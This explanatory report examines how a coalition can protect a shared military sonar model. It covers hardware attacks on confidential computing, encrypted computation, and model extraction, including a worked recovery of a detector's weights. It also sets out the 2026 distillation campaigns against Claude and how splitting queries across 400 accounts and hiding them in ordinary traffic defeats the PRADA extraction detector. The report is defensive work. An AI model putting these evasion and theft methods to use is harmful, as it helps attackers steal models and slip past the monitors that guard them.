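While the encryption key stays the same, identical data at the same address produce the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. When software signs an attestation, it looks up entries in a small table, and the next few bits of the secret signing key determine which entry it reads. Chuang and colleagues learned what each entry looked like in encrypted form, watched the sequence of lookups and worked out the signing key from a single signature. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an unprotected address.

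*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that attacks encrypted memory without needing to read any data. It makes the memory module discard a write, so the processor later reads the old contents and cannot tell that they are out of date. On Intel TDX, this was used to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation. The device can be fitted in minutes and runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

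A stolen attestation key does more damage than reading one machine's memory because it defeats step 4. Whoever has the key can sign a report stating that an ordinary computer is a protected one. The owner finds the signature valid and sends *K*, and the computer's user copies the weights. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on Nvidia's system. They passed the check by presenting another computer's attestation as their own, while running their programs without any protection.

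Intel and AMD do not intend to fix these flaws in current products. Intel said that attacks such as WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection it offers, but added that an optional integrity mode on newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD ruled out mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because it, too, considers such attacks outside the protection it offers. It did the same in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a reply to what was very probably Battering RAM. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies also put DDRop outside the threats they defend against.

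AMD has gone beyond its stated limits before, releasing firmware in December 2025 against a different physical attack, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Changing how a processor encrypts memory is harder, and Intel told Chuang's team that no update could do it. Intel's older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack, but Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic.

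### Why the partner's building matters

These server products were meant for cloud companies, whose customers worry about rogue administrators and malicious software but rely on the company to guard the building. In a shared defence project, the owner wants protection from an intruder who has got past the partner's defences, and perhaps from the partner itself. Either may be able to reach the motherboard, a case Intel and AMD exclude.

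KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the Battering RAM team works, suggested that one way attackers could gain access is through data-centre maintenance staff, and said that the attack leaves no trace. The thieves in RAND's catalogue who posed as night cleaners would have had time to fit an interposer, and a partner that admits unvetted cleaners may not check its memory slots for one.

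Even so, needing physical access makes theft harder. Suppose the weak partner has its usual 20% annual risk of an intrusion, and only one intruder in ten can also get someone to the machine. The annual risk of losing the weights is then 2%, the same as for a strong partner. But this reduction disappears if an employee at the site or the partner's own government wants the weights.

The owner can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to particular processors at known sites. Chuang and colleagues recommend keeping a list of approved processors, and Intel says that platform owners can identify their machines by the certificates they hold. The list prevents a thief from using a key taken from another machine, but it cannot detect an interposer in an approved one. Each approved machine therefore needs a locked room, seals on its case, and inspectors who know what its memory slots should look like.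 A partner that refuses inspection is a poor choice to host the machine, even though the weights are encrypted.

Guards would be enough if every attack needed physical access, but several attacks in 2026 did not:

- Fabricked misdirected memory traffic inside AMD processors during start-up. A malicious host could then read and alter protected memory and forge attestations, with a 100% success rate in the researchers' tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. AMD issued firmware updates.
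- *Mior* (2026) describes a similar attack, made public in September. It sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but critical protections never come into force.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how its researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, from which each chip derives the key that signs its attestations. Someone with that secret could presumably sign a report claiming newer firmware than the machine really has.

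An intruder who has taken over the partner's server from abroad may be able to carry out attacks like these without physical access. An owner should refuse to release keys to affected processors until a fix is available, and plan for the possibility that attackers will learn of the next flaw first. Confidential computing is still well worth using at a partner that would otherwise have an unencrypted copy, but it is a weak reason to send weights to a partner that would otherwise have none.

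### Computing on numbers that stay secret

**Secure multi-party computation** lets several computers calculate a result together without any of them learning the others' secret inputs. A simple version splits each number into random shares. Suppose two countries want the total of their secret numbers, 7 and 5, and keep only the last two digits of any sum, so that 107 becomes 7. One country splits 7 into 62 and 45. The other splits 5 into 81 and 24. Server A receives 62 and 81 and adds them to get 43. Server B receives 45 and 24 and gets 69. Adding 43 and 69 gives 112, which becomes 12, the correct total. Neither server can tell from its own shares what either country's number was.

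Running a model also requires multiplication. If an input *x* consists of shares *x₁* and *x₂*, and a weight *w* of shares *w₁* and *w₂*, then

*x* × *w* = (*x₁* + *x₂*)(*w₁* + *w₂*) = *x₁w₁* + *x₁w₂* + *x₂w₁* + *x₂w₂*

Server A can calculate *x₁w₁* and server B can calculate *x₂w₂*, but the two middle terms combine numbers from both servers, so the servers have to exchange disguised messages to calculate them. A common image classifier with 25 million weights performs about four billion multiplications per image, and steps that compare numbers are even harder.

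Splitting a model into shares could make it harder to steal than a copy held by the strongest partner. If a strong partner with a 2% annual risk of theft holds one set of shares and a weak partner with a 20% risk holds the other, a thief needs both sets, so the annual chance of losing the model is 0.4%, assuming the risks are independent. A 5% chance of a flaw in common software that exposed both partners at once would raise the total to 5.4%. The two partners could also combine their shares to reconstruct the model.

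**Homomorphic encryption** allows one computer to calculate on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. In a toy version, the secret key is 1,009, and the user encrypts a number by adding a multiple of the key. The number 7 might become 7 + 3 × 1,009 = 3,034, and 5 might become 5 + 8 × 1,009 = 8,077. The host adds them and returns 11,111. The user divides by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, 12. Multiplication works too, since dividing 3,034 × 8,077 by 1,009 leaves a remainder of 35. This version would be easy to break, so real schemes add random noise. The noise grows with every multiplication, and removing it before it spoils the answer takes a lot of computing.

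Usually, the partner encrypts its recording and the host runs the model on the encrypted version. Only the partner can decrypt the recording or the result. The weights stay with the host, as they do under ordinary hosted access.

Both techniques are slow. In *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a language model with about 110 million weights on homomorphically encrypted text. Each run took 37.3 seconds on graphics processors, several thousand times longer than the usual hundredth of a second or so, and sent 164 megabytes over the network. In *Cheetah*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) combined both techniques to run the 25-million-weight classifier over a long-distance network. That classifier is closer in size to a model that might fly on an aircraft. Processing one image took just under 2.5 minutes and 2.3 gigabytes of traffic, 46 times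 the size of the weights.

An analyst ashore with one important recording could wait 37 seconds, but a crew listening to 30 buoys would receive new sound far faster than the system could process it. Sending 2.3 gigabytes at one megabit per second would take five hours.

A project can also **split a model by layers**, with the partner running the early layers and sending intermediate results to the host, which runs the rest. This is nearly as fast as ordinary hosted access but keeps only part of the model secret. In the same classifier, the last layer has about two million of the 25 million weights. If the host keeps only that layer, the partner sends 2,048 numbers per image instead of about 150,000. But someone who stole the partner's layers could train a replacement for the last one with a fairly small set of labelled examples.

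If the host keeps more layers, the saving can disappear. At one natural dividing point earlier in the network, the partner would send about 200,000 numbers, more than the original image contains. Intermediate results also reveal a good deal about the input. He, Zhang and Lee (2019) reconstructed recognisable images from them in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*.

### Choosing between the methods

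| Method | Are the weights secret from the partner? | Are the inputs secret from the owner? | Speed | If communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes, except for what answers reveal | No | Normal, plus the link's delay | Stops |
| Confidential computing at the partner | Yes, unless someone breaks the hardware | Yes, if the software sends nothing out | 4% to 8% slower in one test | Continues until a restart |
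| Homomorphic encryption at the host | Yes, except for what answers reveal | Yes | Thousands of times slower | Stops |
| Secure multi-party computation | Yes, unless the servers' operators collude | Yes, on the same condition | Thousands of times slower | Stops |
| Model split by layers | Partly | Partly | Near normal, plus the link's delay | Stops |

Confidential computing is the only method that works on an aircraft that is out of contact, but it also has the most published successful attacks. Of the methods that run at a reasonable speed, hosted access protects the weights best. For a project like the P-8A's, it makes sense to host the model for analysts and planners ashore and send encrypted copies only to sites and aircraft that must operate without a link.

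The main weakness of hosted access is that the host can read the partner's recordings. The host can partly remedy this by running the model in its own confidential virtual machine and letting the partner check the attestation before sending anything. The partner then depends on the hardware to protect its inputs from the host. *TDXRay* (2026) describes an attack on Intel TDX that runs entirely in the host's software, so a partner with very sensitive recordings may prefer to keep them on its own systems.

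### One target and one switch

A single host attracts every thief who wants the model. Even if this tripled its annual risk from 2% to 6%, the risk would still be far below the 26% for the original five holders. But three strong holders with separate copies have a combined risk of 5.9%, so a project with only three well-defended members might gain nothing from hosting. Hosting makes most sense for projects with many partners or a few weak ones.

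Sabotage is a better reason to worry about keeping the model at one host. An attacker who disables the host cuts off every partner at once, and one who alters the weights gives all of them wrong answers. A second site would cut the time with no service from about 3.7 days a year to 53 minutes, if each site works 99% of the time and they fail independently. But the second site needs its own copy, which raises the annual risk of theft from 2% to about 4%.

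The host can also cut a partner off, slow its service or replace the model without telling anyone. European governments worry about this with American suppliers. Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO* argued that unrestrained use of OpenAI's tools is incompatible with sovereignty, and that governments would need compromises on data protection, European servers and an exit strategy. Running the service in Europe would keep the data there, but would not by itself stop the owner from switching it off.

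A sealed reserve copy could provide the exit. Each partner stores an encrypted copy of the weights, and the owner divides the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. The method comes from Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). In its simplest form, any two shares are enough. The owner draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value and gives each partner one point on the line. Two points determine the line and reveal the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. To require three shares, the owner uses a parabola instead of a line.

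If four partners each have a 2% chance of being breached in a year, the fifth has a 20% chance, and breaches are independent, the chance that thieves would obtain three shares of the key that year is about 0.05%. Splitting the key does not slow the model down, unlike splitting the weights. The owner has to update the reserve copy after each retraining, and once three partners open it, they have full copies, with all the risks that brings. Partners that need a model they can use immediately could also keep an older or smaller one of their own, which would make more mistakes but would work without the host's permission or a connection to it.

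## Copying a model by querying it

Hosted access keeps the weights at one guarded site, but every answer the model returns reveals a little about how it works. An intruder who takes over an analyst's account at a partner's base can send in chosen recordings, save the labels and probabilities that come back, and train a second model to give the same answers. This attack, called model extraction, doesn't require breaking into the host, whose logs record an authorised user sending recordings as usual. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that people who once had to break into a company's network to get its technology can now try to clone parts of a hosted commercial model through legitimate access.

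Someone who steals the weights has the model itself, including all its errors. Extraction produces an imitation with different weights, which agrees with the original on some inputs but not others. The imitation is therefore less useful for rehearsing evasion offline, though perhaps not by much. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences against extraction, distinguishes attackers who want a working substitute from those who want only to find where the model switches from one answer to another. Copies made for the second purpose classify much less accurately because they are not built for accuracy. A navy that wants to evade a detector belongs in the second group, so a host should not be much reassured to learn that an extracted copy was mediocre.

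Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and engineers routinely do it with their own models. A large "teacher" model produces outputs for many inputs, and a small "student" model learns to match them. A defence laboratory could distil a large sonar model into one small enough to run on an aircraft. Extraction uses the same technique without the owner's permission, which is why AI companies speak of "illicit distillation" or "distillation attacks".

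Hosting still helps a great deal. In the earlier example of five holders, it cut the annual chance of losing the model from 26% to 2%. If the weak partner still has a 20% chance of an intrusion each year, and one intruder in four stays long enough to extract a useful imitation, the annual chance of losing the model or such an imitation rises to about 7%.

### Recovering a two-input model

Suppose a host runs a tiny submarine detector with two inputs, the strength of a machinery tone (*x₁*) and the level of background noise (*x₂*). It returns the probability

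*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + *b*))

The user does not know the weights *w₁* and *w₂* or the constant *b*. But the formula can be turned round:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + *b*

Each answer therefore gives one simple equation with three unknowns, and three well-chosen queries are enough to solve them.

| Tone *x₁* | Noise *x₂* | Answer *p* | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) |
|---|---|---|---|
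| 0 | 0 | 0.119 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.047 | −3 |

With both inputs at zero, the equation gives *b* = −2. Raising the tone to 1 adds 3, so *w₁* = 3, and raising the noise to 1 subtracts 1, so *w₂* = −1. If the detector raises an alert whenever *p* exceeds 0.5, its boundary is the line 3*x₁* − *x₂* − 2 = 0. The thief can now calculate that at a noise level of 1, a boat whose tone stays below 1 will not trigger an alert.

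Rounding the answers barely protects the model. With two decimal places, the thief would estimate 2.99, −0.95 and −1.99 instead of 3, −1 and −2. If the host returns only "submarine" or "no submarine", the thief can no longer set up the equations, but can take one input on each side of the boundary and keep halving the distance between them. Ten queries locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the original distance. Two crossings determine the boundary line, so the attack takes about 20 queries instead of three.

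In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this kind of equation-solving against models on Amazon's commercial service. On another service, BigML, they used a path-finding method to copy decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests. They also found that an attacker who receives only labels can still train an imitation, though less efficiently.

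Nobody solves 25 million equations to copy an image classifier. The thief instead trains an imitation *g*, with its own weights *v*, on the host's answers:

minimise over *v*: (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*g*(*xᵢ*; *v*), *f*(*xᵢ*; *w*))

This is ordinary training with the host's answers in place of the analysts' labels, so the host is labelling the thief's data.

In 2019 Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz demonstrated Knockoff Nets, an attack that requires very little knowledge of the target model. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli and colleagues, 2019), the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, its training data or even what its categories mean. The attacker sends the model images from ImageNet, a large public collection, and trains a publicly available network on the probabilities the model returns. The targets included classifiers for bird species, indoor scenes and eye disease.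 *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey of such attacks, reports that Knockoff Nets worked well even when the copy had a different architecture from the target, provided that both models had started from networks already trained on other images.

That condition may give a sonar model some protection, because public networks trained on underwater sound are scarcer than those trained on photographs. But a rival navy has plenty of recordings of its own boats to use as queries. The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on having real data like this. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports thousands of queries for Knockoff Nets and millions for attacks that generate their own artificial inputs. Both of the early methods are still used as tests, for example in the experiments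 in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The best evidence that organisations copy models this way on a large scale comes from commercial language models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of harvesting answers from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), described much larger campaigns.

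| Company accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | About 24,000 between the three companies |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | (as above) |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | (as above) |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
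| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

These counts come from Anthropic, which made the accusations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to them, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Not every exchange was used to train a model. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it already had. The companies were improving their own models, and neither report describes a complete replica of Claude.

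Google Threat Intelligence Group also described one extraction campaign that sent more than 100,000 prompts to Google's Gemini models. It traced extraction attempts in 2025 to private companies and researchers, and saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state hacking groups it tracks. There appears to be no public report of anyone extracting a military model.

Unlike a commercial service, a military host does not let strangers open accounts, which helps protect the model. But the resellers who supplied these companies also used login credentials stolen from legitimate customers, and an attacker could use a compromised analyst's account in the same way. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the harvesting with unrelated customers' requests so that no single account looked strange. Anthropic says the pattern became clear only when it compared traffic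 across accounts.

### A detector that watched one client at a time

In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested how this kind of spreading affects a well-known defence. Most of them work for the defence company Thales, and they presented the paper at a military communications conference in May with NATO's needs in mind. The target was a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.4% accuracy, and the attackers had 2,500 queries.

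*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposes a defence that detects copying by measuring how much one client's successive queries differ from each other. In ordinary use, these differences tend to follow a bell-shaped distribution, and PRADA raises an alarm when a client's distribution departs from that shape.

Three figures describe how well a detector does. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of the attack queries that it flags. F1 combines the two:

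F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector can reach perfect recall by flagging everything, or very high precision by flagging only the most obvious case, but F1 stays low if either one is low.

| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client sends every attack query | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients share the queries, each monitored separately | None to measure | 0% | 0% |
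| 400 clients share the queries, logs pooled | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| Logs pooled, attack hidden in ordinary traffic | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

When a single client sent all 2,500 queries, PRADA flagged 1,155 of them (a recall of 46%) and raised no false alarms. A real host would do better than that figure suggests, because it could suspend the account at the first alarm. When the queries were split among 400 clients, each sent only six or seven. PRADA tested none of them, because it was set to wait for 50 queries from a client first.

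Pooling the logs solved that problem until the attackers hid their queries among ordinary ones, at a ratio of one to 99. Recall was then 99.3%, but precision was 1.0% and F1 was 2.0%, the same as for a program that flagged every query. Of about 250,000 queries, roughly 245,000 were false alarms, too many for any security team to work through.

Schwarzer and colleagues conclude that defences should stop relying on statistics about how queries arrive. They recommend that the host monitor all queries together, whoever sent them, and assess what information they would extract. They did not test such a system.

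### From handwritten digits to submarines

A digit classifier is one of the easiest models to copy because the images are tiny and there are only ten categories, which look quite different from one another. A sonar model handles long, noisy recordings of vessels that can sound alike, so copying it should take many more queries, which would be harder to spread across clients. If it took 250,000 queries, 400 clients would have to send 625 each, giving PRADA plenty of data to analyse. To keep every client below 50 queries, the attackers would need more than 5,000 accounts, and a military host may not have that many users.

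Hiding in ordinary traffic also slows an attacker down. Suppose all the partners' analysts together send 2,000 recordings a day. An attacker who wanted 99 ordinary queries for every hostile one could send only about 20 hostile queries a day, and would need four months to send 2,500. The attacker could go faster by adding fake ordinary queries, but then the host would notice that its traffic had doubled or tripled. The host might also retrain the model during those months, and the early answers would then no longer quite match the later ones.

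Schwarzer and colleagues measured how well copying was detected, using only one detector, and do not report how accurate the stolen copies were. Their percentages should not be carried over to a sonar model, but the finding that separate monitoring fails should be, because the failure comes from how queries are counted and does not depend on what the model classifies.

### Pooling logs across a coalition

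If each of five partners watches only its own staff and investigates anyone who sends more than 600 unusual queries, an attacker with one stolen account at each partner can send 500 through each account and collect 2,500 answers without triggering an investigation. Someone who could see all five logs would be much more likely to notice.

A project with a single host has all the queries in one place, provided that each partner lets the host see which analyst sent which query. Many projects will instead have a second host, or partners that run encrypted copies on their own protected machines and keep the logs themselves. Someone then has to ask for the logs, and a partner has good reasons to refuse. The recordings are sensitive, and the list of users shows who works on anti-submarine warfare. Some recordings may have come from a third country under originator control, and a partner may not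 want its allies to find out that it has been hacked.

Partners could share only counts, times and coded account names, which would reveal the five-account attack above if the accounts' query counts rose and fell together. Anthropic identified DeepSeek's accounts partly from identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods, and it shares technical indicators of this kind with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. But counts, times and account names would not be enough for the monitoring that Schwarzer and colleagues recommend, which has to examine the content of the queries.

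As a compromise, the partners could run the monitoring program inside a confidential virtual machine. Each partner checks the attestation, sends in its full logs, and gets back only alarms. The known attacks on confidential computing still apply, and a successful one would expose every partner's logs at once, so some partners will reasonably prefer to share only counts.

Homomorphic encryption makes the problem worse, because the host can count the recordings but cannot read them. Its slowness provides some protection. At the Cheetah experiment's speed of two and a half minutes per image, 2,500 queries would take more than four days.

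### Limits on queries and answers

The simplest defence is to cap the number of queries. *Deep Learning Model Security* (2024) describes the usual version, a limit on how many queries one user or network address can send in a given time. At 100 queries a day, an attack that needs a million would take one account 27 years, so a cap almost rules out attacks with artificial inputs, but an attack that needs 2,500 would take only 25 days. As with PRADA, an attacker can also evade a per-account limit by spreading queries across several accounts, so the project also needs a limit on the whole coalition's use.

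A cap on queries can block legitimate users when they most need the model. If a rival sends ten submarines to sea in a week, analysts will have far more recordings than usual, and a cap based on peacetime use would cut them off. A duty officer at the host should be able to raise the cap within minutes, after checking by telephone that the demand is real.

Coarser answers slow a thief down, but as the two-input example shows, rounding achieves little and labels alone do not stop extraction. Coarser answers are also less useful to an analyst, because a contact with a probability of 0.95 warrants sending an aircraft and one at 0.55 may not. Three bands, such as "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", would keep most of the value to the analyst. Adding random noise is a worse option, because noise too small to mislead an analyst will largely average out when a thief trains on thousands of answers.

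Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives their owners more output to hide or alter to hinder copying. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to alter the probabilities from which a model picks each next word, so that its written reasoning is much less useful for training a copy but the model still performs well. This method can't protect a sonar classifier that returns only one label, because the classifier gives no written reasoning to alter.

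The strongest claim of success also concerns reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* says the measures are restrictions on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage filter that blocks extraction attempts, and bans, usage caps and charges for persistent offenders. The filter blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

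An equally good filter for sonar queries would make pooled monitoring practical. Applied to the 250,000 queries in the digit experiment, it would raise about 250 false alarms instead of 245,000. But requests for hidden reasoning have a recognisable form, whereas a thief's sonar recording may look just like an analyst's. The results also come from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company admits that it does not know how long the measures will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Some legitimate customers have had to rewrite their software because of the measures, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests even when the customer did nothing wrong.

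None of these defences helps if the thief sends no queries. A base that submits 40 recordings a day and saves them with the model's answers has 14,600 labelled examples after a year, more than five times the number of queries in the digit experiment. An intruder who copies that archive can use it to train an imitation. In a similar commercial case, Anthropic says that another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Partners should delete old answers, or store the recordings and answers on separate systems, and guard whatever they keep almost as carefully as a copy of the model.

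## Training a model jointly without pooling data

Hosting, encryption and query limits protect a model once it has been trained. Training a good sonobuoy model requires recordings that several navies may be unwilling to hand over, since such data give away secrets about sensors. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) points out that a slow satellite link may also be unable to carry the files. Yet partners usually patrol different areas and collect different data, so a model trained on all of it would be much better than any one partner's own.

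### Sharing data or sharing models

*Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways for partners to train a model together. The paper, written by researchers from IBM, universities and the American and British defence laboratories, uses the example of a coalition of the United States, Britain and an invented country called Kish. In the data-sharing mode, Britain and Kish send their training data to the United States, which trains one model on all of it. In the model-sharing mode, each country trains a model on its own data and sends only that model to a "fusion server", which combines the three. Most engineers now use "federated learning" to mean only the model-sharing mode.

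The usual way of combining the models is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current weights to every partner.
2. Each partner trains the model on its own recordings for a while, which shifts the weights.
3. Each partner returns its new weights, or just the change from the old ones, called an update.
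4. The server averages what it receives and starts the next round with the result.

The average gives more say to partners with more data:

*w* = Σ (*n_k* / *n*) *w_k*

Here *w_k* is the set of weights from partner *k*, *n_k* is the number of recordings it trained on, and *n* is the total for all partners. Suppose three navies have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 recordings, and after local training their values for one weight are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90. The new shared value is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.57. The server does the same for every other weight.

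Ten training rounds with the 50-megabyte classifier would transfer about one gigabyte to and from each partner, far less than the 320 gigabytes in a thousand hours of sound from one sensor.

Averaging works only if the partners use the same architecture and train at roughly the same pace. They also need the same labels, but one navy may write "trawler" where another writes "fishing vessel". Verma and colleagues suggest that the server send out rules for converting labels and file formats before training starts. They also show that simple averaging can fail when partners' data differ too much. In their example, three sites measure the same electronic component under different conditions, and the averaged model fits its true behaviour badly. The fit improved when the sites exchanged a few samples, or when each site's model was applied only to conditions that its own data covered. Exchanging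 samples, however, reveals some of the data that the partners wanted to keep secret.

### Military trials

The most advanced public example is Chandler, a prototype language model that three American nuclear weapons laboratories trained together while each kept its own data. *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, 2025) describes how Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore used open-source Nvidia software to collect the three sets of weights after each phase of training, average them and send the result back to each laboratory. The laboratories first had to sign a memorandum covering data management and weight transfers, even though they are in the same country and work for the same agency. The article gives no accuracy figures, so Chandler is evidence that the method runs on large, dissimilar computers, but not yet that it produces a better model.

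Sherpa.ai, which sells a federated-learning platform, published measurements in *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026). The company split a public set of drone photographs, showing seven kinds of military target, unevenly among four computers that stood in for drones. Each computer trained for ten rounds. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a model finds more of the real targets and raises fewer false alarms.

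| Target | Each drone trains alone | Federated | All data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven kinds | 0.467 | 0.714 | 0.732 |
| Artillery | 0.440 | 0.775 | 0.767 |
| Missile | 0.317 | 0.692 | 0.728 |
| Radar | 0.359 | 0.603 | 0.681 |

In a vendor's simulation, federated training achieved 93% of the overall gain from pooling data, and about three-quarters of the gain for radars. All the photographs came from one collection with one set of labels, which makes averaging easier than it would be for navies with different sensors and habits. A real coalition should therefore expect a smaller share of the gain.

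No one appears to have published results from a trial in which several countries trained a military model without pooling their data. *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (Uppsala University, 2025) reports that NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, took on the Swedish company Scaleout's federated-learning project for reconnaissance drones in February 2025, but no figures from it seem to be public. In *On collaborative artificial intelligence and cybersecurity operations between allies*, Bogdanov, who works for Cybernetica, an Estonian company that develops such technology, still called for pilot projects to prove the idea.

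AUKUS has been more willing to share data than this literature assumes. Janes reported that the partners shared both data and AI models in the 2023 trial at Upavon. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes the army's three-week experiment with drone swarms that year, in which soldiers labelled images of battlefield objects and the three countries worked on sharing the training data. The P-8A project may still have kept each country's data separate, because sonar recordings are more sensitive than photographs of vehicles.

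In another arrangement, allies bring their models to Ukraine's data. Ukraine's defence minister said in March that a new platform lets partners train on combat imagery without Ukraine giving away sensitive data, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. The collection includes millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that British companies gained access in September through a body called Avengers AI Labs. Ukraine keeps its archive under this arrangement, but the risk shifts to the companies, which have to consider who else could copy their weights from the platform.

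### Every partner receives the model

Federated learning protects each partner's recordings, but it normally gives every partner the whole model. A partner cannot train weights it doesn't have, so the server has to send a full copy at the start of each round. In *Federated Learning for Object Detection*, every node also receives the finished model to use independently. A ten-round project with five partners produces five copies of the final weights and dozens of copies of earlier versions, which may be nearly as good.

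For the five holders in the earlier example, the annual chance of losing the model would be 26%, the same as if the owner had handed out copies. If the partners instead sent their recordings to one strong partner and used the model remotely, the chance would be 2%, but that would also be the chance of losing everybody's recordings at once. The choice depends on whether the partners are more afraid of losing the recordings or the model.

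The partners can make different choices. Four strong partners could train together by federated learning while the weak one sends its recordings to one of them and gets hosted access in return. That lowers the chance of losing the model to about 8%. The weak partner has to hand over its recordings, but they may be safer at an ally's laboratory than on its own network.

Some methods aim to train a model without giving partners access to its weights. A partner could train inside confidential computing hardware so that its own staff cannot read the model, although the physical attacks on that hardware would still work. DAIS, the American and British research programme behind the Verma paper, later developed a method in which each partner sends a description of how its data are distributed, and the server trains on artificial samples generated from those descriptions. DAIS's *One Shot Federation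 for Coalition Model Sharing* claims performance equal to central training. The method was meant to save bandwidth, but it would also let partners contribute without holding the model. However, a description accurate enough to generate realistic submarine noise would itself be sensitive.

### What an update reveals about the data

A partner that keeps its recordings at home can still reveal information about them through the model updates it shares, because each update depends on the data that produced it. In the two-input submarine detector from the discussion of model extraction, training on a single recording shifts the constant *b* by some amount *s* and each weight by *s* times the matching input. Suppose a partner trains on one recording and reports that *w₁* rose by 0.24, *w₂* by 0.06 and *b* by 0.30. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives 0.8 and 0.2, which are the tone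 strength and noise level in the recording.

With millions of weights and many recordings the sums no longer come out so neatly, and an attacker has to search instead. The attacker guesses an input, calculates the update it would have caused, compares that with the real one, and adjusts the guess:

minimise over *x*: *d*(*u*(*x*), *u**)

Here *u*(*x*) is the update that a guessed input *x* would produce, *u** is the update the partner actually sent, and *d* measures the difference between them. Reconstructing the input from the update in this way is called gradient inversion, and early demonstrations recovered recognisable photographs.

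More realistic tests are reassuring. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on three models that detect objects in images. All three resisted when trained in the normal way, even if an update came from a single image. One of them, YOLOv8-nano, leaked when its normalisation layers used stored averages instead of averages from the current images. This finding is relevant to drones because Sherpa.ai used the same model in its drone experiment, but partners can prevent the leak by changing that setting.

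Five of the seven researchers in the study by Valadi and colleagues work for Scaleout, which sells federated learning. The researchers assumed that the server follows the rules and has no special knowledge of the partners' data. But an allied navy running the server for a sonar project would have a large archive of similar recordings. The researchers accept that attacks with such knowledge can be considerably stronger, and they did not run any tests on sound data.

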